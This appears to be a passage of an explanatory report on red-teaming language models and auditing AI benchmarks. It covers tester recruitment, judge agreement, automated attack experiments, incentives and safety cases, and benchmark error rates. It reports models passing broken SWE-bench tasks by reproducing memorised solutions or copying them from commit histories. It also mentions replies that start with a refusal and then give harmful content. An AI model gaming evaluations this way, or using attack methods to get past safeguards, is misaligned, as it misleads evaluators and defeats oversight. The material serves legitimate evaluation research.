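In the 2024 exercise, neither race nor gender alone predicted how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but adding combinations of the two to the statistical analysis significantly improved its fit. The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. These group comparisons were exploratory, so they need confirmation.

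Even with better instructions, the organisers still needed testers who fitted the assignments. They spread the attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups, but fell short where they could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men. Testers could keep at most about five parameters in mind, and specialists may work less well if a template prevents them from following their own judgement.

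### Topics that testers missed

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with Anthropic's and with those from a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, where participants tested eight models. They also included conversations that real users of an AI system had flagged for undesirable behavior by the system. They took up to about 4,000 conversations from each source, used software to group similar ones into 20 clusters, and named the clusters by hand. The percentages below come from their counts for six of the clusters.

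| Cluster | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13.5% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gender and race bias, women | 2.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Account passwords and security | 2.6% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% |

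The assigned instructions clearly moved testers towards the intended subjects, giving the organisers control over where testing was concentrated. But the instructions did not spread testing more evenly across subjects. The three largest clusters contained 56% of the *STAR* conversations, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The three exercises also used different models and different people, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

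All three exercises largely missed what users had complained about. Advice, images and software made up 44% of the conversations users flagged and less than 1% of the testers' conversations overall. Part of the gap may come from differences in writing style, which can affect the clustering, and from test interfaces that did not let people upload documents. Many of the users' complaints may also have been about poor answers rather than dangerous ones. Still, the medicines team could read its users' complaints before it writes instructions, since this takes little effort and might reveal a subject that no tester would think of.

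### Judges who disagree

The number of failures found depends on who judges the conversations. Agreement about whether an attack had succeeded was only poor to fair in the exercise by Ganguli and colleagues, who deliberately left "harmful" undefined. A tester's own rating is also a doubtful measure because, after 20 minutes of trying to provoke a model, a person may be inclined to count a mildly rude reply as a success.

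In *STAR*, two people other than the tester rated every conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and each wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a rating. The organisers kept all three ratings.

This system sends the sharpest disagreements to an arbitrator, but it can miss some that matter. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are opposite verdicts but only one step apart, so a conversation with those two ratings gets no third opinion. A team that needs a yes-or-no decision should send these conversations to an arbitrator as well. The third rating is not an independent vote, because the arbitrator has read the other judges' arguments.

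Agreement was 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to "broke" and "didn't break". The written reasons showed that some people had read the rules differently. They disagreed about whether a fictional story could promote a stereotype, and whether the model was to blame if the tester had tricked it. Clearer rules could settle such questions for all 8,360 conversations, rather than leaving a third judge to settle them one conversation at a time.

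*STAR* also matched judges to subjects. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the organisers usually chose judges from the group that the tester had tried to make the model attack, but gave some conversations to outsiders for comparison. Members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with 39% for outsiders (the figure in the paper's table; its text says 30%). For hate speech alone, the figures were 50% and 41%. The difference for stereotypes was small and could have been due to chance.

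The two groups also noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement. There is no answer key to show which group was more accurate, so when Weidinger and colleagues give priority to the people the remarks would hurt, they are deciding whose judgement should count.

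Spending money to recruit testers from the targeted group changed the judging more than the success rate of attacks. Testers made the model break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations when they belonged to the group and 29% when they didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Testers from the group might still have found different failures.

Judges can agree much more closely. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two people assessed replies from six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Their agreement exceeded 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure, for every model, language and question. In English, they always agreed on whether a model had refused a request. They disagreed on whether the reply was harmful in 4.4% of 720 cases, and on whether it was helpful in 9.6%.

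Anyone can see a refusal, but harm and helpfulness require judgement. Two people can also agree on how to read the rules more easily than the 286 who judged conversations for *STAR*. The medicines team could ask its judges whether a reply states a dose above the leaflet's maximum before asking whether the reply is harmful. The judges would probably agree more often about the dose, and their answers would show whether they disagreed about the facts or about how serious the reply was.

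### How instructions change the success rate

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 works, of which 38 used human testers and 190 used automated ones. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, examples, definitions of harm, time limits and pay. Two exercises said to test the same system for the same harm may differ on almost all of these.

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which AI systems carried out all the attacks. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from each of five real exercises with human testers for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts for each version and tried them on five models, making 22,500 attacks. Another AI system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the replies, and 20,812 attacks were usable.

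| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad, intermediate or very specific harm | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With or without examples | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With or without definitions of harm | 15.1%, 18.7% |

As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell for physical harm and harm to autonomy. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with more specific ones. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a specific target helps an attacker concentrate, but this is of little use if developers have guarded that target closely.

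The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In a statistical analysis of the results, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. A developer who compared two models using different instructions could therefore mistake a difference between instructions for a difference in safety.

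The 20,812 attacks provide only weak evidence about the effects of examples and definitions. Only two of the five original sets of instructions contained examples, and only two contained definitions, so any other feature of those sets could explain the results. The experiment also used only one intermediate and one very specific target for each kind of harm. For autonomy, for example, both concerned copyright. The results for "specific" instructions may reflect the particular targets rather than how specific the instructions were.

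The largest limitation in applying these results to human red-teaming is that no people took part. A definition of harm that could help a person recognise a subtle failure may make an AI attacker refuse to cooperate. An AI attacker may also imitate examples more or less closely than a person would. The main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker, but this was also an AI system. The researchers say their simulations cannot replace research with human participants.

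Examples might also have raised the success rate by leading the attacker to repeat what had already worked. The medicines team could test this by giving all its recruits the same instructions but including examples for only half of them. It should compare the number of distinct failures as well as the success rate.

### Hours, wages and prizes

Pay for human testers varies widely between exercises. The lowest amount that Feffer and colleagues found was $38 for a brief session in a Korean study, whose participants had been targets of a local stereotype. The highest was $2,000 for ten hours of work by cybersecurity professionals. Most of the exercises whose size they list had fewer than 100 testers, but a 2025 competition for prize money had over 1,000. They took the instructions they attribute to the UK's AI Security Institute from that competition.

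These amounts can't show what an extra dollar buys, because better-paid testers had different skills and attacked different systems. How an organiser calculates pay may matter as much as the amount. The two exercises with the most detailed records illustrate this.

| | Ganguli and colleagues | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 38,961 | 8,360 |
| Basis of pay | Mostly per set of five conversations | Time worked |
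| Usual length | 1 to 4 turns | 16 turns on average |
| Testing time per conversation | Up to about 6 minutes | About 12 minutes |

Someone who earns a fixed amount for five conversations earns more per hour by keeping them short. *STAR* paid for time so that nobody had a reason to rush. It also encouraged ten to fifteen turns, while Ganguli and colleagues had asked for about four, so pay explains at most part of the difference in length. A failure that appears only late in a long conversation had little chance of showing up in Ganguli and colleagues' earlier exercise.

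Offering a prize for each failure found biases testers more strongly towards easy failures. Suppose the medicines team offers $50 per failure, and a tester knows one kind that takes 20 minutes to find and suspects another that would take ten hours on average. The easy kind pays $150 an hour and the difficult one $5. The team would have to offer $1,500 for the difficult failure to match the easy kind's hourly rate. Even then, a tester who searches for ten hours has a 37% chance of earning nothing, if the chance of finding the failure is the same in every hour.

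Weidinger and colleagues warn that rewards for quick or easily recognised harms can make testers cluster even more around familiar weaknesses. Time limits can have the same effect. Feffer and colleagues describe a competition that gave no points to entries that needed more than a set number of turns. This rule rewards efficient attacks but discourages testers from looking for failures that develop slowly.

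Paying only the first person who reports a failure reduces repetition. If 40 equally fast testers compete for the $50 prize for the easy failure, each can expect $1.25 for 20 minutes' work, or $3.75 an hour, and the difficult failure becomes the better choice. But testers rarely know how many rivals they have. Paying only the first reporter also gives them a reason to report a failure before investigating it properly and to hide promising ideas from one another.

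The organiser also has to decide what counts as the same failure, as with the Good–Turing estimate. With a narrow definition, the organiser pays for many versions of one finding, while a broad one means that only the first person to report a failure in a category gets paid. Prizes that rise with severity encourage people to look for more important failures, but judges then have to make another subjective decision, and this one affects someone's income. One compromise is to pay everyone by the hour and add a bonus for failures that are both new and serious, so that people can afford to spend a day on an idea that doesn't lead to a finding.

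### Reviewing human and automated tests

A successful exercise can produce more material than its organisers can assess. *STAR* used 1,614 hours of testing and 1,622 hours of judging, so judging took about half of the labour. At the same rates, the medicines team could collect and judge about 260 conversations in its 100 hours. Without judging, it could collect about 520, but only the testers would have checked how many had failed.

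A public event makes the imbalance worse if hundreds of people can test at once but only a small group of specialists can review their reports, because more testers then mean a longer queue. Organisers can ask for the conversation, the rule and a short explanation in a standard form, and group similar reports before a specialist sees them. They can also review serious claims first, but this requires someone to judge seriousness quickly, and a hurried reviewer may rank unfamiliar reports last.

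Automated testing removes most of the work of making attempts, but people still have much of the work of reviewing the results. Feffer and colleagues used an AI judge because they had too many replies to read. They warn that a different judge could have produced completely different success rates.

Suppose the medicines team runs 5,000 automated tests, of which 50 produce a real failure. An AI judge flags 90% of the failures and 3% of the safe replies. The team receives about 193 flagged conversations, of which 45 are real failures. Reviewing all 193 as thoroughly as *STAR* did would take about 37 hours. Reviewing the other 4,807 to find the five missed failures would take more than 900 hours.

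Most of the 45 real failures might also be variations on one or two weaknesses. A fair comparison with human testers would therefore give both methods the same total budget, including setup and review, and count the distinct failures that independent judges confirmed. It would also record who ran the comparison, since a company that sells automated testing has an interest in the result.

In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, organisers often chose human testers for their knowledge of a field and let them switch between attacking and judging. Automated systems usually had separate attackers and judges and a fixed number of attempts, and could work through technical interfaces that human testers seldom used. The medicines team could run automated tests on ordinary questions about hundreds of drugs and have its pharmacists review the replies that the AI judge flags and test ideas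 that depend on clinical experience. It should also give the pharmacists a random sample of the unflagged replies to estimate how much the judge misses.

### Incentives in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The argument depends on an estimate of how much effort someone would need to get that help despite the safeguards.

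The developer first asks specialists to write a representative set of harmful requests. Each red-teamer then tries to get the assistant to fulfil as many as possible, and the developer plots each person's fulfilled requests against hours spent, giving one curve per red-teamer. A partly useful reply counts as a fraction, and a reply as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards counts as 1.

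Unlike a prize for each success, this measure shows no further progress on the list when a tester finds 50 versions of the same easy answer. The curve rises a lot when someone finds a way to fulfil many different requests, which is also the discovery that should worry the developer most.

The argument requires that red-teamers be more competent on average than the inexperienced people they stand in for, have competitive resources and be "well-incentivized". If they give up early, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. For example, if a contractor on a flat fee records 20 hours before fulfilling the first request but seriously tries for only five of them, the curve overstates the necessary effort fourfold. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to try to raise the estimated risk as much as they can, so a developer could tie the red-teamers' bonuses to that estimate.

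The testers also have to face the same setbacks as real users. A real user who makes suspicious requests might lose their account, but if the developer kept banning its testers, they would spend much of their time getting back in. In the example, the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to their record for each ban they would have received, so they still have a reason to avoid bans. If a tester works for three hours and would have been banned twice, and a separate exercise found that replacing an account takes two hours, the developer counts seven hours.

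An average can hide the most important tester, the one who needs the least time. If four people need 2, 20, 30 and 40 hours, the average is 23 hours, but one of the four needs only two. Clymer and colleagues keep a curve for each person and use the whole distribution to estimate risk. This seems a sensible precaution, given how much the crowdworkers in 2022 differed from one another.

Few exercises have lasted as long as the attacks that this safety case considers. It defines a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work by a person with less than $30,000 to spend. The longest human exercise that Feffer and colleagues mention lasted two weeks, and many took hours. A developer would therefore have to extrapolate the curves beyond the tested period, which is risky if an attacker makes a breakthrough after that period ends.

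Testing also continues after release in this plan. The developer pays members of the public to report ways around the safeguards, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours to block the reported methods. Quick repairs should reduce repeated claims for the same finding, because the method stops working. The developer must also respond before the estimated risk passes a preset limit. The example allows one month for this, which Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

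### When testers find nothing

A report that testers found no failure means little unless it also states how much effort they made and what kind. Suppose a failure takes the medicines team's testers an average of 200 hours to find, and their chance of finding it is the same in every hour. They then have about a 61% chance of finding nothing in 100 hours. If the team didn't know the average, 100 hours without finding a failure would let them say with 95% confidence only that it is more than about 33 hours.

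That figure applies to the testers who did the work. If a specialist is ten times as fast, the same result rules out only failures that the specialist would find in less than about three hours on average. Session length also matters. If 200 people test for half an hour each, they can't find a failure that takes 40 minutes of conversation to develop, even though they spend 100 hours in total.

Feffer and colleagues point out that such a result also covers only the harms named in the instructions. The medicines team could report that ten pharmacists, paid hourly with a bonus for new and serious failures, spent 100 hours looking for dangerous dosing advice in English and found none. Readers would then know that nobody had tested the chatbot in Yoruba, and that an attacker willing to spend three weeks on it might still succeed.

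## Audits of benchmarks built from difficult questions

Someone has to judge each red-teaming conversation after it happens. For a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, experts write reference answers in advance, and a program can then score any number of models against them. One wrong reference answer therefore affects every model's score.

Suppose the medicines team builds a benchmark of 2,000 drug questions, and 100 of them are broken, but the team doesn't know which. A question is broken if a correct answer gets no credit, perhaps because the reference answer is wrong or the question leaves out the patient's age.

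### Why errors gather among the unsolved questions

Let b be the share of broken questions and s the share of valid questions that a model gets right. If the model never gets credit for a broken question, its unsolved questions consist of all the broken ones (b) and the valid ones it fails, (1 − b)(1 − s). The broken share of the unsolved questions is therefore

b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

| Model's success on valid questions | Valid questions unsolved | Broken questions unsolved | Broken share of the unsolved |
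|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,900 | 100 | 5% |
| 50% | 950 | 100 | 10% |
| 80% | 380 | 100 | 21% |
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 51% |
| 99% | 19 | 100 | 84% |

The same 100 questions are broken in every row. Someone who examined a mediocre model's failures would find that most were caused by the model's errors. If they did the same two years later with a much better model, they would find that half were caused by broken questions, and might wrongly conclude that the dataset had deteriorated.

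The table also suggests that money for checking is better spent on the questions the model fails than on a random sample. If the model solves 95% of the valid questions, 195 questions remain unsolved. A pharmacist who rechecked those would see all 100 broken questions, while one who rechecked 195 questions at random would see about ten.

### The hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified

Each problem in SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming skill, comes from a real bug report or feature request in an open-source Python project. The model must write a fix given the description and the project's code. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. These tests were written with the original fix, so they may depend on details that only the original programmer would have known.

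In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such problems by having three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best score on it had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or flawed problems were causing the remaining failures.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every problem that an engineer flagged. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

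In 49 of these, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A model could write a good solution and fail because it used another name. In 26 others, the tests checked for things that the description did not mention. For example, the original repair to one mathematical function fixed three separate faults, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one. The other seven had miscellaneous flaws.

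The 59.4% error rate applies only to the 138 audited problems, which were chosen because a strong model, o3, often failed them. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If the other 362 contained no flawed problems, o3 consistently solved 87% of the valid ones, and the formula converts an overall error rate of 16.4% into 59.4% among the problems it did not consistently solve. The rate for the full set could be higher than 16.4%, since nobody audited the 362.

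If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. A model that scored 80.9% would then be close to the maximum, and about six in seven of its failures would be on flawed problems. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that the parameter was added in a particular version of the software, which suggests that the model had seen the release notes in training. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

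The formula's assumption that models never solve broken questions can therefore be wrong. If the medicines team's model got credit for half of its 100 broken questions, the broken share of the unsolved questions would be 34% instead of 51%. The 50 credited questions would count as solved, so an audit of failures would miss them.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro. Developers have an interest in blaming their models' failures on the test, but OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had solved some problems from memory.

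### SWE-bench Pro and scores that are too high

SWE-bench Pro's programming tasks are longer and more realistic, but they too were extracted automatically from the history of software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

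This audit ran an automated filter over the whole public set, which analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined only those tasks. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and judged it before looking at the automated analysis.

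The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. Unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified, these are percentages of all public tasks. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If 5% of those were broken, each count would rise by about 22.

The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. Such tests raise scores, whereas overly strict tests lower them.

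The best score, 80.3%, is a sign that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved every valid one. Weak tests can't explain all of these passes, because if only the tasks with other faults were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75% on the engineers' figures and 77% on the agents'.

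Some models may have passed by guessing what the tests required, and others by finding the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

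### Expert review of FrontierMath

Programming tasks taken from old projects were not written as exam questions, and many make poor ones. FrontierMath is a better test of what experts can achieve because mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark and other mathematicians reviewed them. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) introduced the *FrontierMath* benchmark for the research organisation Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI and contributions from more than 60 mathematicians. Reviewers checked each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and a second review of a random sample found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this rate to those of other major benchmarks and promised more expert review and larger rewards for reporting errors.

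In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* put the benchmark's original error rate at 7%, reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

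The table uses the changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The hardest problems (Tier 4) were no more likely than the others to contain an error, but Epoch AI removed them about eight times as often (14%, compared with less than 2% of the rest).

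Selection can't explain why the 2024 estimate was so much lower, because the second reviewers worked on a random sample. If 42% of those problems already had errors, the reviewers noticed only about one in eight. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark had grown in the meantime and the 2026 review may have counted smaller faults. But a reviewer who reads a solution and finds each step plausible can easily miss a mistake that would be obvious to someone who solved the problem independently, which few people will do when it takes hours or days.

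The errors also change how to interpret the October 2025 analysis. Epoch AI had pooled all its test runs and found that models had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (57%) at least once. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that 20% of the benchmark's problems were valid but probably too hard for the models of the time.

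A problem with a wrong reference answer would remain unsolved however many times models attempted it. If errors had made 43% of the problems impossible to get right, models could have solved at most 57%, the share they had already solved. This match is probably partly a coincidence, because models may have gotten credit despite some of the errors. Still, many of the problems that looked too hard in 2025 were probably faulty.

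Later scores also support this. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 before the corrections. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5, a newer model from Anthropic, 87% and 88% after them. Because the models differ, the corrections explain only part of the difference in scores. But even if Fable 5 solved every problem in Tiers 1 to 3 that had needed no change, it must also have solved at least about 75 of the 123 corrected ones.

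All the models scored higher after the problems were corrected, but their ranking stayed much the same, as expected under the formula's assumptions. If a model never gets credit for a broken problem, its score is (1 − b)s, so errors shrink every model's score by the same proportion. With b at 42%, models that solve 90% and 60% of valid problems would score 52% and 35%. The better model still comes first, but its lead falls from 30 points to 17. The old version could therefore be used to choose between two models, but it was badly misleading about how close models were to expert level.

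Individual errors can still affect only some models. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded faults in two problems, one in the grading program and one in the wording. Correcting the grading program gave credit to five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 that had answered correctly. After Epoch AI reworded the other problem, only two models solved it. Each problem was worth about two percentage points in a set of 48. The errors lowered only the strongest models' scores, because weaker models would have failed both problems anyway.

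### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) asked experts around the world for questions at the limits of human knowledge and published 2,500 of them. Human reviewers considered a question only if several leading models had answered it incorrectly. Questions with wrong reference answers were therefore over-represented among those that reached reviewers, just as writers' mistakes were over-represented among the apparent failures of the medicines team's filter.

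Human review could have removed most of these, but it was brief. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check the answer's accuracy. A few minutes is rarely enough to find out whether an unfamiliar claim about an enzyme is true, though it may be enough to see that a question is clear and difficult.

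FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), one of its agents searched the scientific literature for evidence about the answers to 321 questions, and independent experts also examined them. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

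Models had already failed all the questions when the benchmark's makers selected them, although FutureHouse did not itself choose questions on that basis. FutureHouse's result applies only to chemistry and biology. The error rate could be quite different in mathematics, where a proof or calculation supports each answer. An answer that conflicts with a published paper is also not necessarily wrong, since the paper may be out of date or the question's writer may know the subject better.

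The exam's developers ran their own check in response and revised their paper. They found an error rate of 18% in a health-focused subset. They added that the rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to reject a question, a rule they considered close to FutureHouse's approach.

The developers' objection is reasonable, because the measured error rate can depend heavily on how many experts must dispute an answer before it counts as wrong. Suppose three experts review a question whose reference answer is correct, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly disputing it. At least one will dispute it 27% of the time, but a majority will do so only 3% of the time. Requiring a majority therefore prevents most mistaken disputes from counting as benchmark errors, though it can miss an error that only one specialist can spot. Even by the developers' lower figure, almost one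 answer in five was doubtful.

Other groups have since tried to repair the exam. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. Zhai, Wang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, verified and revised the exam's questions in *HLE-Verified* (2026).

### How GPQA paid for difficulty and agreement

*GPQA*, by Rein and colleagues (2023), tried to prevent the same problem through its payments. It contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the subject. Each question went through several people:

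1. The writer supplied a question, an answer and an explanation.
2. A second expert in the field answered it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it.
3. A third expert answered the revised version.
4. Three skilled people from other fields tried to answer it, with full access to the web but not to AI assistants.

The question writer earned a bonus for each expert who answered correctly and each non-expert who answered incorrectly. Both groups earned bonuses for correct answers, which gave them a reason to try.

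A question writer who is paid only for defeating people or models earns as much for a wrong reference answer as for a difficult question. GPQA instead pays one bonus when experts answer correctly and another when non-experts answer incorrectly. A question with a wrong reference answer would still earn the non-expert bonus but would probably lose the expert one, while an easy question would earn only the expert bonus. The writer earns most from a question that experts can answer and non-experts can't look up.

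Despite these incentives, experts chose the reference answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Non-experts chose it 34% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Some of the remaining 26-point gap between experts and the reference answers may reflect limits in the experts' knowledge, since a biologist may be unable to answer a valid question from another part of biology. But the gap also leaves room for a fair number of wrong reference answers that this process could not identify.

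Rein and colleagues also published GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions on which the experts mostly agreed with the question's writer and most non-experts failed. Suppose ten of 100 questions have a wrong reference answer, and each expert picks the reference answer on 70% of the valid questions and 10% of the broken ones. If the filter requires both experts to pick it, about 44 valid questions survive and probably none of the broken ones. The filter therefore also removes about half of the valid questions, and these are likely to be the hardest. Expert scores on the surviving questions are high partly because of the filter, so they are a poor estimate of how well experts do on questions of that kind.

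### What the checking cost

Three non-experts attempted each of GPQA's 448 questions, and each spent more than half an hour per question on average. That adds up to over 670 hours, excluding experts' time. This work showed that the answers were hard to look up, but provided little evidence that they were correct.

The first screening of SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 individual reviews, three for each of 1,699 problems. The 2026 audit took at least 828 more to find 82 flawed problems, or about ten per flawed problem. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers each reviewed the same 286 tasks, for a total of 1,430 reviews, or about six for each of the 249 broken tasks they found. Without the automated filter, the same engineers would have needed 3,655 reviews to cover every task.

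Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 147 faulty problems in FrontierMath and removed the other 12, which made the benchmark a much better measure. OpenAI abandoned both programming benchmarks without repairing them. Rewriting the tests would have fixed the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, but models had already seen the solutions. A team that may want to repair its benchmark later should therefore keep the questions private.

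More reviewers of the same kind may add little, as FrontierMath's second review suggests. Some of the evidence that exposed the faults in the programming tasks did not exist in 2024. By 2026, engineers could examine dozens of sensible solutions that the tests had rejected. OpenAI argues that AI models have also made such faults much easier to find. People still found more faults than the agents did on SWE-bench Pro, so the agents seem better suited to choosing what experts read than to replacing them.

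The medicines team could start by running several strong models on its 2,000 questions and asking a pharmacist to solve the ones that every model fails, without seeing the reference answers. The pharmacist should also check a random sample of the remaining questions, because a model might make the same mistake as the writers, such as missing a footnote about older patients, and be marked correct. Correcting only the failures would also tend to raise scores, since nobody would look for wrong answers that had been marked correct. If the sample contains 300 questions and all are sound, the 3/n bound puts the broken share of the remaining questions below about 1%.

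## Interviews with annotators and red-teamers

If a pharmacist misses the footnote about older patients, a golden question will reveal the mistake but not its cause. She may have been short of time, afraid of a penalty for skipping the item, or tired of reading about overdoses. Researchers have asked annotators and red-teamers about such pressures. Their answers suggest several ways working conditions could lower label quality or leave cases uncovered, but very few of the studies also measured work quality.

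### Curiosity, fun and concern about harm

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews were held in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and lasted slightly under an hour on average. The researchers first approached the people who were most active in online discussions of these attacks, then asked each to suggest others. They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from what interviewees say instead of testing one chosen in advance.

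Most interviewees attacked models in their own time because they were curious or found it fun. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. Some had professional reasons, such as a job on a red team or the hope of getting one. Many mentioned the social credit they got for sharing a good example online.

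People who attack models out of curiosity will work unpaid, but they choose what to work on. Someone who enjoys getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead may have no interest in checking the maximum doses of 40 common drugs. Most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. If a failure takes an average of 200 hours to find, a tester has about a 2% chance of finding it in a four-hour afternoon. Most interviewees also kept no organised record of what they had tried, so a team that relied on them couldn't tell which approaches remained untested.

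Inie and colleagues did not score the attacks, so the interviews can't show whether curious testers found more failures than other testers, or different ones. Professional red teams for language models barely existed at the time, and the mix of motives may have changed since.

### Good attacks, stopping and checking

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make models fail. The researchers found 107 suitable people through two public repositories, ranked them by how often others downloaded or cited their work, and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students. The researchers based their questions on each person's published work to make idealised accounts less likely.

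Twenty interviewees treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts. To them, a good set of attacks often succeeds, covers many kinds of failure and avoids repetition. One interviewee complained that most of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, were rewordings of one another. The other two treated red-teaming as detecting bad content, such as hate speech, and compared results with predefined labels.

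Interviewees often found it hard to say whether an attack had succeeded. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, or a reply might begin with a refusal and then give the harmful information anyway. Interviewees also objected to simple scoring of replies that sounded dangerous but were useless, such as fictional instructions for building a bomb. Counting these replies as successes raises the reported success rate, even though they contain no usable harmful information.

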